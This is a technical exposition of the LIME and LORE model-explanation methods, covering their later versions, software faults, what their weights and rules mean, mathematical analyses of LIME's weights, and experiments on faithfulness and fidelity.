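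The original LORE was also narrower in scope than LIME. It worked only on tables, and only on classifiers with two possible decisions.

### Later versions

The original method can give different rules for the same x on different runs, because the search is random and small changes in the samples can alter a decision tree considerably. To address this, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2024) introduced LORE_sa (for "stable and actionable") in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*. LORE_sa generates five neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each, merges the trees into one, and reads the rules from it as before. It is slow, taking more than five minutes per explanation on average in their tests.

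Users can make the advice actionable by listing features that must not change or that can change in only one direction. Before counting violations, LORE_sa discards any path that breaks these constraints. In the paper's other version of the loan example, the applicant's sex replaces the job, and one of the two counterfactual rules requires a male applicant to be female. Once the user marks sex as fixed, only the rule about income remains.

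Several other changes deal with weaknesses of the original:

- The fitness functions compare f's probabilities, where f provides them, and not just its decisions.
- If the merged tree disagrees with f about x, the algorithm starts again.
- LORE_sa runs each counterfactual instance through f and drops it if f does not give the predicted decision.
- The method can explain classifiers with more than two classes, and those that give one input several labels.

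The check on counterfactual instances covers only one input per rule, so f's prediction may still differ from the rule's on other inputs that satisfy it. LORE_sa also leaves redundant conditions, such as the clerk's age, in the decision rule, on the grounds that its rules are short anyway.

For text and images, LORE_sa uses LIME's interpretable representation, and the genetic search deletes words or hides patches. In one example, a random forest classifies a handwritten digit as a 9, and according to a counterfactual rule, it would classify the digit as a 4 if a certain patch were white. The artificial texts and images can be as unrealistic as LIME's. Guidotti and colleagues suggest generating more natural ones with autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. *Open the Black Box* (2018), from the same group, separately proposes merging local explanations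 such as LORE's into a global one.

### Faults in the software

Running LORE has turned up problems that the papers don't mention. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) compared LORE with their own rule-based method in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*. They used XAI-Lib, a Python library that LORE's developers recommend over their older code.

The library replaces a categorical feature such as job with one column per possible value, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. It then treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so a rule may contain a meaningless threshold below 0 or above 1. A rule may also require an applicant to have two jobs at once, which is impossible if the job feature has a single value. In rare cases, the library returned no rule.

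Bewley and colleagues corrected the rules before scoring them. They moved thresholds inside the range to 0.5 and ignored those outside it. When a rule required several values of one category, they picked one at random. They left out cases without a rule. Their results therefore describe a repaired version of LORE. The repairs may not always have helped, since a value picked at random can produce a rule that the tree does not support.

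The faulty categories seem to come from the library and not from the method, because the tree learner in the 2018 paper splits categories directly by value. The missing rules could come from the method itself, although Bewley and colleagues don't identify a cause. The 2018 algorithm doesn't guarantee that its search for inputs with the other decision will find any. If it finds none, all the labels are the same, and the tree has no path from which to take a counterfactual rule. So if an applicant gets no counterfactual rule, some change to her application might still have got her the loan.

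## What a LIME weight and a LORE rule assert

A LIME explanation might read "refund: +0.2", and a LORE explanation "if age ≤ 25, job = none and amount > 5,000, then deny". Each abbreviates a statement that also specifies the function it describes, the inputs it covers and the alternative to which x is compared.

### A word's weight

To explain f's score for a text, LIME uses weighted copies of the text with some words deleted. "refund: +0.2" means that, across these copies, f's score was about 0.2 higher when every "refund" was kept than when every "refund" was deleted, comparing copies that kept the same other words from the explanation.

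The copies can be missing many words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that a copy's sample weight depends only on how many different words LIME deleted, not on which ones. With the library's default kernel and a text of reasonable length, the average copy, after weighting, has lost about 30% of its words. People rarely write like that, so f's training data may have contained nothing similar. The feature weight describes f's scores on both these fragments and nearly complete texts.

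Copies with "refund" also differ from copies without it in other ways. LIME first picks how many words to delete, so a copy that still contains "refund" is probably a fuller one. Before weighting, such a copy has lost about a third of its words on average, and a copy without "refund" has lost about two thirds. If f gives higher scores to fuller texts, a raw comparison would make every word look helpful. Fitting all the words together corrects for this. For a very wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight of a word is roughly proportional to

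E[f | this word is present] − the average of E[f | another word is present] over the other words

where E[f | …] is f's average score over the copies that meet the condition. "Refund" therefore gets a large positive weight if f scores the copies that keep "refund" well above the copies that keep some other typical word. Since LIME only deletes words, the weight is no guide to what f would do if the writer had put "exchange" instead.

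A full statement of a LIME weight should also include the kernel width, because changing the width can change the weight's sign, as it did for "good" in the "not good" review. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" against the width and found that the weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

### A patch's weight

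Images allow a simpler formula if LIME tosses a coin for each patch. For a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive

weight of a patch = 2 · (E[f | the patch is visible] − E[f])

Each patch is visible in half the samples, so this equals f's average score with the patch visible minus its average score with the patch hidden.

That average can be far from the effect of hiding the patch in the original photograph. Suppose f outputs 1 if three particular patches are all visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding any one of them in the original changes the output from 1 to 0. But among the samples where the first patch is visible, a quarter also have the other two visible, so f's average is 0.25 with the first patch visible and 0 with it hidden. LIME gives each of the three patches a weight of 0.25, a quarter of the effect of hiding that patch in the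 original.

The weight also depends on what replaces the patch. Garreau and Mardaoui note that even an important patch can get a weight near zero if the replacement looks like the original.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) criticises LIME's greyed-out images as unrealistic and proposes a variant, LIME-G, which fills the hidden patches with generated content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. This may well give more natural samples, but it also changes the meaning of the weight, which now measures the patch's effect relative to whatever the generative model put in its place. If the model replaces a dog's ear with another plausible ear, the ear may get almost no weight, even if f relies heavily on ears.

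### A weight in a table

For tables, the default weight compares being in x's bin with being outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the formula for a very wide kernel, which with the default four bins is

weight of a feature = 4/3 · (E[f | the feature is in x's bin] − E[f])

The LIME weight works out as f's average inside the bin minus its average over the other three bins. It is easily mistaken for a slope, the change in f when the feature goes up a little. Suppose the probability of refusal rises steadily with the amount requested, and averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the four bins. An applicant in the second bin gets a weight of 0.3 − 0.37 = −0.07, and an applicant in the third gets 0.4 − 0.33 = +0.07. The signs are opposite, although asking for more would make refusal more likely for both of them. The applicant with the negative weight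 could easily conclude that the size of her request was helping her and that she had no reason to ask for less.

Because LIME draws each feature separately, age and length of employment are uncorrelated in the samples, even if they are strongly correlated in the bank's data. The weight for "age 18 to 29" therefore compares younger and older people with the same mix of jobs and loan amounts, although that mix differs between the bank's younger and older customers.

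Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME gives any two instances in the same bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, so the weight isn't specific to the applicant. A 29-year-old whom f accepts and a 19-year-old whom f refuses get the same weights if all their features, including age, fall in the same bins.

For any type of data, the weights belong to g. Together with the intercept they add up to g(x), which can differ noticeably from f(x). In a credit data example from *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, a random forest outputs a probability of 0.143 and a linear surrogate with three features outputs 0.283, so the three weights account for a prediction about twice as high as the forest's. An additive model with all nine features gets much closer, at 0.148, but is harder to read.

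### The decision rule and its definition

LORE's definition of an explanation has a similar gap between f and g. In their abstract, Guidotti and colleagues describe the decision rule as one "which explains the reasons of the decision", meaning the black box's decision. Their Definition 3.3 requires less of a local explanation. It starts from the tree's decision about x and requires that x satisfy the decision rule, and that both this rule and the counterfactual rules be consistent with the tree. A rule is consistent with the tree if it is an instance of the tree's decision logic.

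The black box f does not appear in Definition 3.3. An earlier definition requires LORE to derive the tree from f and x by some process, but sets no standard for how well the tree must match f. A tree that failed to reproduce most of f's decisions could still supply a local explanation under Definition 3.3.

Guidotti and colleagues want more than that. They try to learn a tree that accurately mimics f near x, and one of their measures of success, "l-fidelity", compares the tree with f on the inputs that the decision rule covers. But whether the tree matches f still has to be tested, and it may match well for one applicant and badly for the next. LIME's link to f is slightly stronger in theory, because f appears in the loss that g minimises, though the best available g may still fit poorly.

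The loan applicant's rule means that the tree LORE fitted around her refuses every input with an age of 25 or less, no job and an amount above 5,000. The tree may also refuse inputs that don't meet all three conditions.

The tree gives the same prediction to everyone who meets the rule's conditions, including many people who are nothing like the applicant. A 19-year-old car owner who wants 500,000 and has no job meets them all. LORE searches for inputs close to x, so it may never have run f on anyone like him. The rule generalises about f from about 1,000 neighbours, and it has the least support where there were none.

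### What a counterfactual rule offers the applicant

One of her counterfactual rules is "if age > 25 and amount ≤ 5,000, then grant". It means that the tree would have granted her the loan if she had been 26 and asked for 5,000, even with no job and no car.

Both of her counterfactual rules need two changes. LORE selects the counterfactual rules that need the fewest changes, so no single change would make the tree predict that she gets the loan. Asking for 5,000 at the age of 22 would not be enough.

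She will naturally read the rule as a statement about the bank, and that statement can be false. The bank's model, f, might have its age threshold at 27 or accept older applicants only if they have a job. In either case, f refuses the 26-year-old whom the tree accepts. Such disagreements were common in Guidotti and colleagues' own tests.

The rule can also fail her even if f and the tree agree perfectly today, because she won't be 26 for another four years. By then the bank may have trained a new model, and she may have a job, other debts or a different credit history. A counterfactual rule describes how the current model would respond if part of the application form changed and the rest stayed the same.

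Some changes are also impossible, so LORE_sa lets users exclude them. In a footnote, Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old, for whom "age ≤ 25" looks like a smaller change than "age > 30" but is impossible because people can't get younger.

### Three ways to read an explanation

Users can read the same line of output as a claim about how the model responds to changed inputs, a claim about causes in the world, or advice. These readings can differ greatly, as in a case that Garreau and von Luxburg retell from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because these patients got the quickest treatment.

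Suppose LIME gave asthma a negative weight in explaining one of this model's predictions. The weight could accurately describe how the model treats asthma, and that would be a good reason not to use the model. It would be false as a claim about the world, because asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. Using it to guide care would be dangerous, because a hospital that gave asthma patients lower priority would take away the prompt treatment that had probably kept them alive.

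The mistake is harder to notice when the weights look sensible. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards "flu", and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu, as they intend. But LIME only measures how the prediction changes when it removes a symptom from the patient's record. Sneezing doesn't cause flu, so a patient who suppresses a sneeze still has it.

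Loan explanations are the most likely to be read as advice, and Guidotti and colleagues encourage this by presenting counterfactuals as ways to obtain "actionable recourse", such as improving an application for a benefit. The rule "If job = clerk and car = yes, then grant" reads like advice to buy a car, which could hurt our applicant. Car owners in the bank's records may have repaid their loans because they had savings, and buying a car would reduce hers. Even if the purchase got her the loan, it could leave her less able to repay it. Whether she should buy a car depends on prices, her other options and her chances of keeping up the payments, and LORE has no data on any of these.

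The methods support only the claim about the model, since they only change inputs to f and record the outputs. That claim holds only as far as g matches f, which users can sometimes check directly. The blog post *LIME* (2016), by one of the method's developers, explains a random forest that gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.31, and the blog post reports that it does. This confirms the weights as a description of the forest near that one text, but it is not evidence about atheists, since both words come from the email header.

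A LIME weight and a LORE rule each describe the model's behavior only near x. Ribeiro and colleagues write that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", and Guidotti and colleagues do not aim for "a single description of the logic of the black box for all possible instances". An explanation for one pneumonia patient is therefore not enough to establish how the model treats asthma in other patients.

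| Output | What it means | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|
| LIME weight for a word | How much g's score differs between keeping and deleting the word, fitted over weighted, cut-down copies of the text | The effect of deleting the word from the original text alone, or of replacing it with another |
| LIME weight for an image patch | The same comparison between the patch and its replacement, with other patches also hidden | The effect of the object's absence from the scene |
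| Default LIME weight in a table | How much g's score differs between x's bin and the other bins | A slope, or the effect of a small change to x |
| LORE decision rule | The tree gives this decision to every input that meets the conditions | That f always does so, or that an input which fails a condition gets a different decision |
| LORE counterfactual rule | The tree gives the other decision to every input that meets the conditions | That f will do so, or that the person can or should make the change |

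## Mathematical results on LIME's weights

A linear model is a good test of LIME because we know the right explanation. If f(z) = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + b, then raising the first feature by 1 changes the output by the slope a₁, whatever the other features are. Garreau and von Luxburg ask why anyone should trust a method on a deep neural network if it fails on a model this simple.

### The formula for a linear model

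In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculated the weights that LIME gives a linear model of tabular data when the number of samples is large. They altered the method slightly to make this possible. Their samples come from a single normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their kernel measures the distance between the actual values of x and z, not between the lists of ones and zeros. Since σ now stands for the spread of the samples, ν stands for the kernel width. The weight of a feature with slope a is then

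−aθ / (α(1 − α))

The symbols α and θ describe where the kernel puts the sample weight along this feature. Multiplying the normal curve of the samples by the kernel gives a second normal curve, with mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃:

μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²)

σ̃ = νσ / √(ν² + σ²)

The mean μ̃ lies between the average sample and x, and moves towards x as the kernel narrows. The share of the second curve's area that falls in x's bin is α. If the bin runs from q₋ to q₊, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, then

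θ = σ̃ · [φ((q₊ − μ̃)/σ̃) − φ((q₋ − μ̃)/σ̃)]

So θ is positive if the second curve is higher at the bin's upper edge than at its lower edge, and negative if it is lower.

The printed theorem leaves out the square root and defines σ̃ as ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²), which is the variance of the second curve. The integrals in the paper's appendix are correct only with the square root. If ν and σ are both 1, the printed definition gives 0.5 and the correct one gives 0.71, so weights computed from the main text will usually be wrong.

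Some algebra makes the formula easier to read:

weight = a · (average of the feature inside x's bin − average outside it)

Both averages use the sample weights. LIME draws each feature independently and this kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so samples inside and outside the bin have the same weighted average on every other feature, and those features' contributions to f cancel. The feature's weight is therefore its slope times a multiplier that depends on x, the bins and the kernel but not on f, so a feature with zero slope gets zero weight.

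The weights approach these values as the number of samples n grows. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

The multiplier can vary a lot. Suppose the only feature is sampled from the standard normal distribution and binned into quartiles, with edges at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. With a very wide kernel, μ̃ is 0, σ̃ is 1 and α is 0.25. If x is in the top quartile, the curve's height is 0.318 at the lower edge and 0 at the upper end, so θ is −0.318 and the weight is 0.318a/0.1875, or about 1.69a. If x is in the third quartile, the heights are 0.399 and 0.318, so θ is −0.081 and the weight is about 0.43a. The model has the same slope in both quartiles, but the weight is nearly four times as large in the top one. Below the median the signs reverse, and the weights are about −0.43a in the second quartile and −1.69a in the bottom one.

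Garreau and von Luxburg found the same thing in a simulation with ten features and the model f(z) = 10z₁ − 10z₂. The weights of the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's slopes for them are equal in size. The other eight weights were zero apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users shouldn't read much into the size of a weight.

### Weights that vanish or change sign

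The multiplier can also be zero. Take the same standard normal feature, with x = 0.6, close to the upper edge of the third quartile. The theorem gives these weights for different kernel widths:

| Kernel width ν | μ̃ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0 | +0.43a |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.05a |
| 0.88 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.25a |

At a width of about 0.88, μ̃ is exactly in the middle of the bin. The second curve is then equally high at both edges, θ is 0, and the weight is 0 however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg give the general condition for this:

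ν² = σ² · (2x − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μ)

Here the right-hand side is (1.2 − 0.674)/0.674 = 0.78, and its square root is 0.88. If the right-hand side is negative, no width makes the weight zero.

With a narrower kernel, the weight has the wrong sign. Most of the samples outside the bin that still affect the fit are just above 0.67, because x is much closer to that edge than to the other. If a is positive, f is higher there than inside the bin, so being in the bin appears to lower the output. A user who narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local can therefore reverse the weight's sign, even though f is a straight line.

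In the ten-feature simulation, reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation but not the first. The kernel was still wide enough to give the first feature a weight, so a user would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the second was missing.

### The surrogate's error at the instance

Comparing g(x) with f(x) doesn't reliably catch such cases. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear f, these two numbers generally differ, and that more samples don't close the gap. Their formula for g(x) amounts to the value of f at the weighted average of the samples in x's bins. The surrogate's input only records which bins x is in, so g(x) can't equal f(x) unless x is at that average or the errors on different features cancel. When they repeated their simulation 100 times, the errors clustered around the non-zero value that the theory predicts.

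They treat this error as a hint about how reliable an explanation is, while noting that LIME is meant to be interpretable and not to predict accurately. In the example with x = 0.6, it is a poor hint, because the error gets slightly smaller as the explanation gets worse. If b is 0, then f(x) is 0.6a. With a very wide kernel, g(x) is 0.32a, an error of 0.28a. The error falls to 0.26a at the width where the weight is zero, and to 0.24a at a width of 0.5, where the weight has the wrong sign.

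### The default version for tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses the library's default kernel, which depends only on the number of bins on which a sample and x differ. It also covers any bounded f, not just linear ones. It still simplifies LIME by leaving out feature selection and the ridge penalty, though the penalty has almost no effect at the default settings.

For a linear f, the weight is now

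a · (average of the samples in x's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

The kernel width doesn't affect this result, because the default kernel reduces the weight of every sample outside the bin by the same factor, regardless of the sample's distance from x. The reversal in the table above therefore can't happen with the default kernel and a linear model.

The choice of bins can still make weights vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg used training data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance near the middle. With four bins, an instance just above zero is in a bin whose samples average 2.5, and the other three bin averages have a mean of −0.83, so the weight is 3.33a. With five bins, the instance is in the central bin. The samples in that bin average 0, as do those in the other four bins together, so the weight is 0. In their experiment with ten features, going from four bins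 to five brought every weight close to zero.

The default four bins can have the same effect if a feature is skewed, as amounts of money often are. Suppose the sampled loan amounts average 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 9,000 in the four bins. The mean of the first, second and fourth averages is also 4,000, so an applicant in the third bin gets a weight of zero for the amount, even if the model is linear and uses only the amount.

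For non-linear models, the width can still change a weight's sign, as it did in the "not good" review. Garreau and von Luxburg found another case in a smooth model of wine data. They recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory. A large width makes the weights more stable but less local.

Two other results hold for every bounded f. One is that the weights for f₁ + f₂ are the weights for f₁ plus the weights for f₂. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations, which lets us understand forests by studying single trees.

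The other result is that a feature f doesn't use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME draws this feature independently of the rest, so f has the same weighted average whether or not the feature is in x's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a wine-quality model that ignored six of its features. A clearly non-zero weight is therefore evidence that f uses the feature. But the vanishing weights show that a feature f does use can also get a weight of zero, so a zero weight doesn't prove that a bank's model ignores a forbidden feature.

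The guarantee behind these results is weak for realistic numbers of samples. With ten features and four bins, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ samples, while the library takes 5,000 by default. The formulas were still accurate in experiments with linear models of 10 and 20 features, where the average weights over 100 runs at default settings closely matched the predictions. The theorem identifies the values that LIME's weights approach, but experiments are needed to measure how close a single run gets.

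### Models that split the input space into boxes

A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes and gives the same output everywhere inside a box. Because explanations add up, LIME's explanation of a tree follows from how it explains a model that outputs 1 inside one box and 0 outside it.

Suppose a tree refuses only applicants who are in the youngest quarter by age and the highest quarter by loan amount. A young applicant asks for an amount in the lowest quarter. The tree accepts her, and would at any age. But with a very wide kernel, LIME gives her age a weight of +0.25 towards refusal, the same weight it gives the age of a young applicant who is refused a large loan.

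This happens because the tree refuses the quarter of samples in her age bin that have a large amount, and none of the samples in the other age bins. The weight is correct as an average over all the amounts LIME sampled, but it is misleading about her, since changing her age alone would not change the tree's decision. The kernel doesn't help much, because a sample that differs from her only in the amount still counts as close, however large the amount. With the default width, her age gets a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for the applicant whom the tree refuses.

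Garreau and von Luxburg call such weights artefacts. They give the example of a two-feature tree trained on a function with a single bump. For instances far from the bump, where the tree is flat, LIME still gave a large weight to the feature on which the instance lined up with the bump. Smooth models built from Gaussian bumps produced the same artefacts. They suggest that a kernel using the actual distance between x and z might fix this.

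They also expect the problem to be less visible with many features, because an instance is then less likely to line up with a box. That is reasonable for boxes with limits on many features, but a tree may test only two features out of ten, and the unused ones drop out of the calculation. The default kernel is also wider with ten features. In the loan example, the formula then gives 0.24 for the accepted applicant and 0.27 for the refused one, a larger artefact than with two features.

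### Text models

Averaging over many deletions helps when any of several sets of words is enough to produce the model's output. Mardaoui and Garreau consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, removing one word at a time never changes the output, so every word would look irrelevant, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example. For a long review and a very wide kernel, their formulas describe the model fairly, giving "food" a LIME weight of about 0.7, "about" and "everything" about 0.2 each, and every other word close to zero. In their experiments at the library's default settings, these three words also got large weights and the rest got weights near zero.

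They also studied linear models of text. The inputs to these models are TF-IDF values, which are higher the more often a word occurs in the text and the fewer texts in the collection contain it. The values for each text are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. For a word with coefficient λ in the model, Mardaoui and Garreau find approximately

weight = 1.36 · λ · (TF-IDF value of the word in the original text)

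A word with coefficient 2 and TF-IDF value 0.3 contributes 0.6 to f but gets a weight of about 0.82. The weight is higher because the scaling raises the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes others. This multiplies all the weights by nearly the same factor, so it doesn't affect the words' ranking. But a word with the same coefficient can have different weights in two texts, because its TF-IDF value depends on what else the text contains.

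The derivation assumes that the kernel is infinitely wide and that no single word dominates the TF-IDF values. Its predictions were still very close to the results of 100 LIME runs at the default kernel width on a text with 29 different words.

### Image models

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain an exact result for a linear model, which holds for any kernel width:

weight of a patch = Σ (coefficient of the pixel) · (pixel value − replacement value)

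The sum runs over the pixels in the patch. By default, the library replaces a hidden patch with its average colour. If the model responds to the overall brightness of a patch, all the patch's pixels have the same coefficient, so their differences from the average cancel. The patch then gets a weight of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. Replacing hidden patches with black avoids this, unless the patch is already black.

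Large neural networks are not linear, but a linear function may approximate them between the original image and the image with all its patches replaced. The slope at the original image alone is a bad basis for this approximation, since it can be almost zero when a network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui average the slope for each pixel along a straight line between the two images and replace the coefficient in the formula with this average. The result is the sum of the integrated gradients of the patch's pixels. Integrated gradients is another explanation method, which multiplies each pixel's average slope by its change in value.

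They compared each method's five highest-ranked patches on 1,000 images per network. The score is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Random choices would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Small (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| Three deeper networks | Small (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.71 to 0.81 |
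| MobileNetV2 | Full-size photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Full-size photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Full-size photographs | 0.35 |

A score of 0.35 means the two lists typically share two or three of their five patches. That is far above chance, but the agreement is weakest for the networks people would most want to explain. The network with the near-perfect score classified only 35% of images correctly. Even where the rankings agreed, the weights differed considerably. For tree-based models there is no connection, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. The overlap is not evidence that either explanation is right, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether the integrated gradients were good explanations.

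Where the two methods agree, integrated gradients take less computation. They needed 20 slope calculations per image, compared with 1,000 queries for LIME. But calculating the slopes requires access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only send it inputs would still need LIME or a similar method.

### Why the proofs don't extend to LORE

All these formulas depend on two properties of LIME. Its sampling ignores f's outputs, and weighted least squares has an exact solution in which those outputs appear only as a weighted sum. LORE has neither property, because its genetic search depends on f's decisions and its tree learner picks one split at a time. LORE's explanations also can't be added as LIME's can, because they explain decisions, such as refusing a loan, rather than numbers. A comparable analysis of LORE would require tracing both the search and the tree learner step by step.

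## Experiments on faithfulness and stability

Where the formulas don't reach, we depend on experiments, and the cleanest of these use a model whose important features the researchers already know.

### Models with known answers

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses in a prediction. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited both so that no prediction used more than 10 words. For each test review, they measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that LIME listed. Recall averaged over 90% for both kinds of model.

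That is much better than chance, since ten random words from a review with 100 different words would include only about a tenth of the right ones. LIME also beat a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The greedy method did badly on decision trees, where changing one word often has no effect.

But the test was easy, because LIME was also allowed 10 words, so it never had to leave out a word the model used. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong words. If the model used six words, LIME could list those six plus four irrelevant ones and score 100%. A word counts as found even if its weight has the wrong sign.

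Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, set a harder test. Their simplest model has six independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f(X) = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0

If X₆ is negative, the output depends on X₁ and X₂, and a good local explanation should list those two. Amoukou and Brunel left X₆ out of the scoring and counted only as many variables from each explanation as mattered locally, so every wrong variable displaced a right one. Their other two models switch between formulas in the same way but add curved terms or interactions. The table shows the share of locally important variables that each method found.

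| Method | Linear pieces | Curved terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

LOCO is a global method that measures how much worse predictions become without a variable. It gives every case the same explanation, yet LIME did only about as well as LOCO or slightly worse, probably because LIME's samples fall on both sides of X₆ = 0. With default settings, about half of the samples would come from the region where X₃ and X₄ determine the output, and the kernel hardly reduces the weight of those samples.

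R-LOCO is Amoukou and Brunel's own method. It groups cases in which the same variables matter and applies LOCO within each group. The test models consist of exactly such groups, so the comparison suits R-LOCO. The right answer is also debatable near the switch. If X₆ is −0.01, a tiny increase makes X₃ and X₄ the variables that matter, so an explanation that mentions them isn't obviously wrong.

An earlier experiment suggests that sampling closer to the case being explained can help. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, used a decision tree to divide inputs with eight features into six regions, and made three features important in each region. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case per region. LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions, and in several regions it missed the features that mattered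 within them. For one case, Zhang and colleagues cut the spread of the samples to a tenth, and LIME then found all three local features.

The evidence from this experiment is weaker than it looks because the known answer describes how Zhang and colleagues generated the data, which may differ from what the forest learned. Their printed labelling rule would also give every input the same label, so the paper seems to omit a detail.

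Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can build models that mislead explanation methods such as LIME. None of the researchers discussed above designed a model to do this.

### Agreement with the black box's decisions

Most models have no known correct explanation to check against, so researchers compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, randomly marked a quarter of the words as features a user wouldn't trust, deleted them from a review, and recorded whether f's prediction changed. They then checked whether each explanation would have led a user to expect the change. LIME did better than the three alternatives for every model they tried, though two of the alternatives list words without weights, which makes them less suited to this task.

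In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on a simpler measure, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives x the same decision as f. They used the German credit data, COMPAS, and Adult, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Each table cell lists LORE's score first, then LIME's.

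| Black box | German credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE was clearly better for random forests, whose outputs jump from one value to another much like those of LORE's own trees. LIME was better for neural networks on two of the three data sets. Guidotti and colleagues tried LIME with two to ten features and reported its best score, which favored LIME.

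Some of the gaps are small. The German credit test set has 200 people, so a score of 0.925 against 0.880 means that LORE matched the forest's prediction for nine more people, which could be luck. The COMPAS gap for random forests is more convincing because it is larger and the test set has about 2,000 people.

All these scores evaluate each explanation on a single input. A surrogate that refuses every applicant would agree with f on everyone f refuses, but its explanation would be worthless. A high score therefore doesn't show that the surrogate found the right features, though a low score is still a bad sign.

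### Counterfactual advice that fails

LORE's counterfactual instances are a harder test, because the surrogate has to match the black box's prediction for a changed version of x. In the 2018 experiments, the two predictions agreed for 59% of these instances, averaged over three data sets and three kinds of black box. At that rate, if LORE gives ten refused applicants one changed application each, the bank's model would still refuse about four of the changed applications.

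Part of the problem is that these instances lie just past the tree's threshold. Suppose a clerk has an income of 800, and the tree's threshold for acceptance is 900 but f's is 950. The counterfactual instance has an income just above 900, so f still predicts refusal, although it would predict acceptance at an income of 1,000.

Inputs further inside the rule may do better. Across all the artificial inputs that satisfied a counterfactual rule, the agreement between the tree and the black box had an F1 score of 0.756. We can't compare an F1 score directly with the 59%, but 0.756 is still low for something a person might act on.

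An applicant should ask the bank to run its model on the changed application before she changes anything in her life. This takes one query, and LORE_sa now does it automatically. The result shows only what the current model would do with that exact application.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* applies a similar test to LIME and SHAP as part of LEAF, a set of metrics. The test finds the point closest to x where the linear surrogate outputs exactly 0.5, runs f there, and measures how far f's output is from 0.5. In one example, a neural network gives a 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. The point found with SHAP's surrogate differs in three features, including a fall in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the network's score there is about 0.49.

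This example was chosen because it worked well. On the drug-consumption data, which has 10 features per person, the surrogates located the boundary reliably only for linear and logistic classifiers, which people can read without an explanation method. They did moderately well for random forests with SHAP and poorly for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### How the choice of inputs changes fidelity

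LORE's fidelity of 0.993 was measured on the same inputs used to fit the trees, and a decision tree with enough branches can match almost any set of labels it is fitted to. We would need to test the trees on new inputs from the same neighbourhoods to know how well they describe f there.

The score also depends on the formula used. F1 is calculated for one of the two decisions, such as "grant". It combines the share of the surrogate's grants that f also makes with the share of f's grants that the surrogate also makes. Suppose f and the surrogate each grant 10 out of 100 loans, but only five of those loans are the same. They agree on 90 applicants, but F1 is 0.5.

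LORE's F1 fidelity of 0.993 is higher than the single global tree's partly because the two were scored on different inputs. On the Adult data, the global tree agreed with the black boxes on 90.1% of people, but its F1 fidelity for the same people was 0.750. LORE's neighbourhoods contain roughly equal numbers of both decisions, which makes a high F1 easier to get.

LEAF's metrics show the same problem for LIME and SHAP. For one person in the drug-consumption data, LIME's surrogate had a fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP's had 0.375. But the test points came from the kind of neighbourhood that LIME uses to fit its surrogate and SHAP does not. SHAP was more accurate at x itself. Its four listed features gave an output of 0.67, compared with 0.72 from f, whereas LIME's surrogate was off by 0.22 on average.

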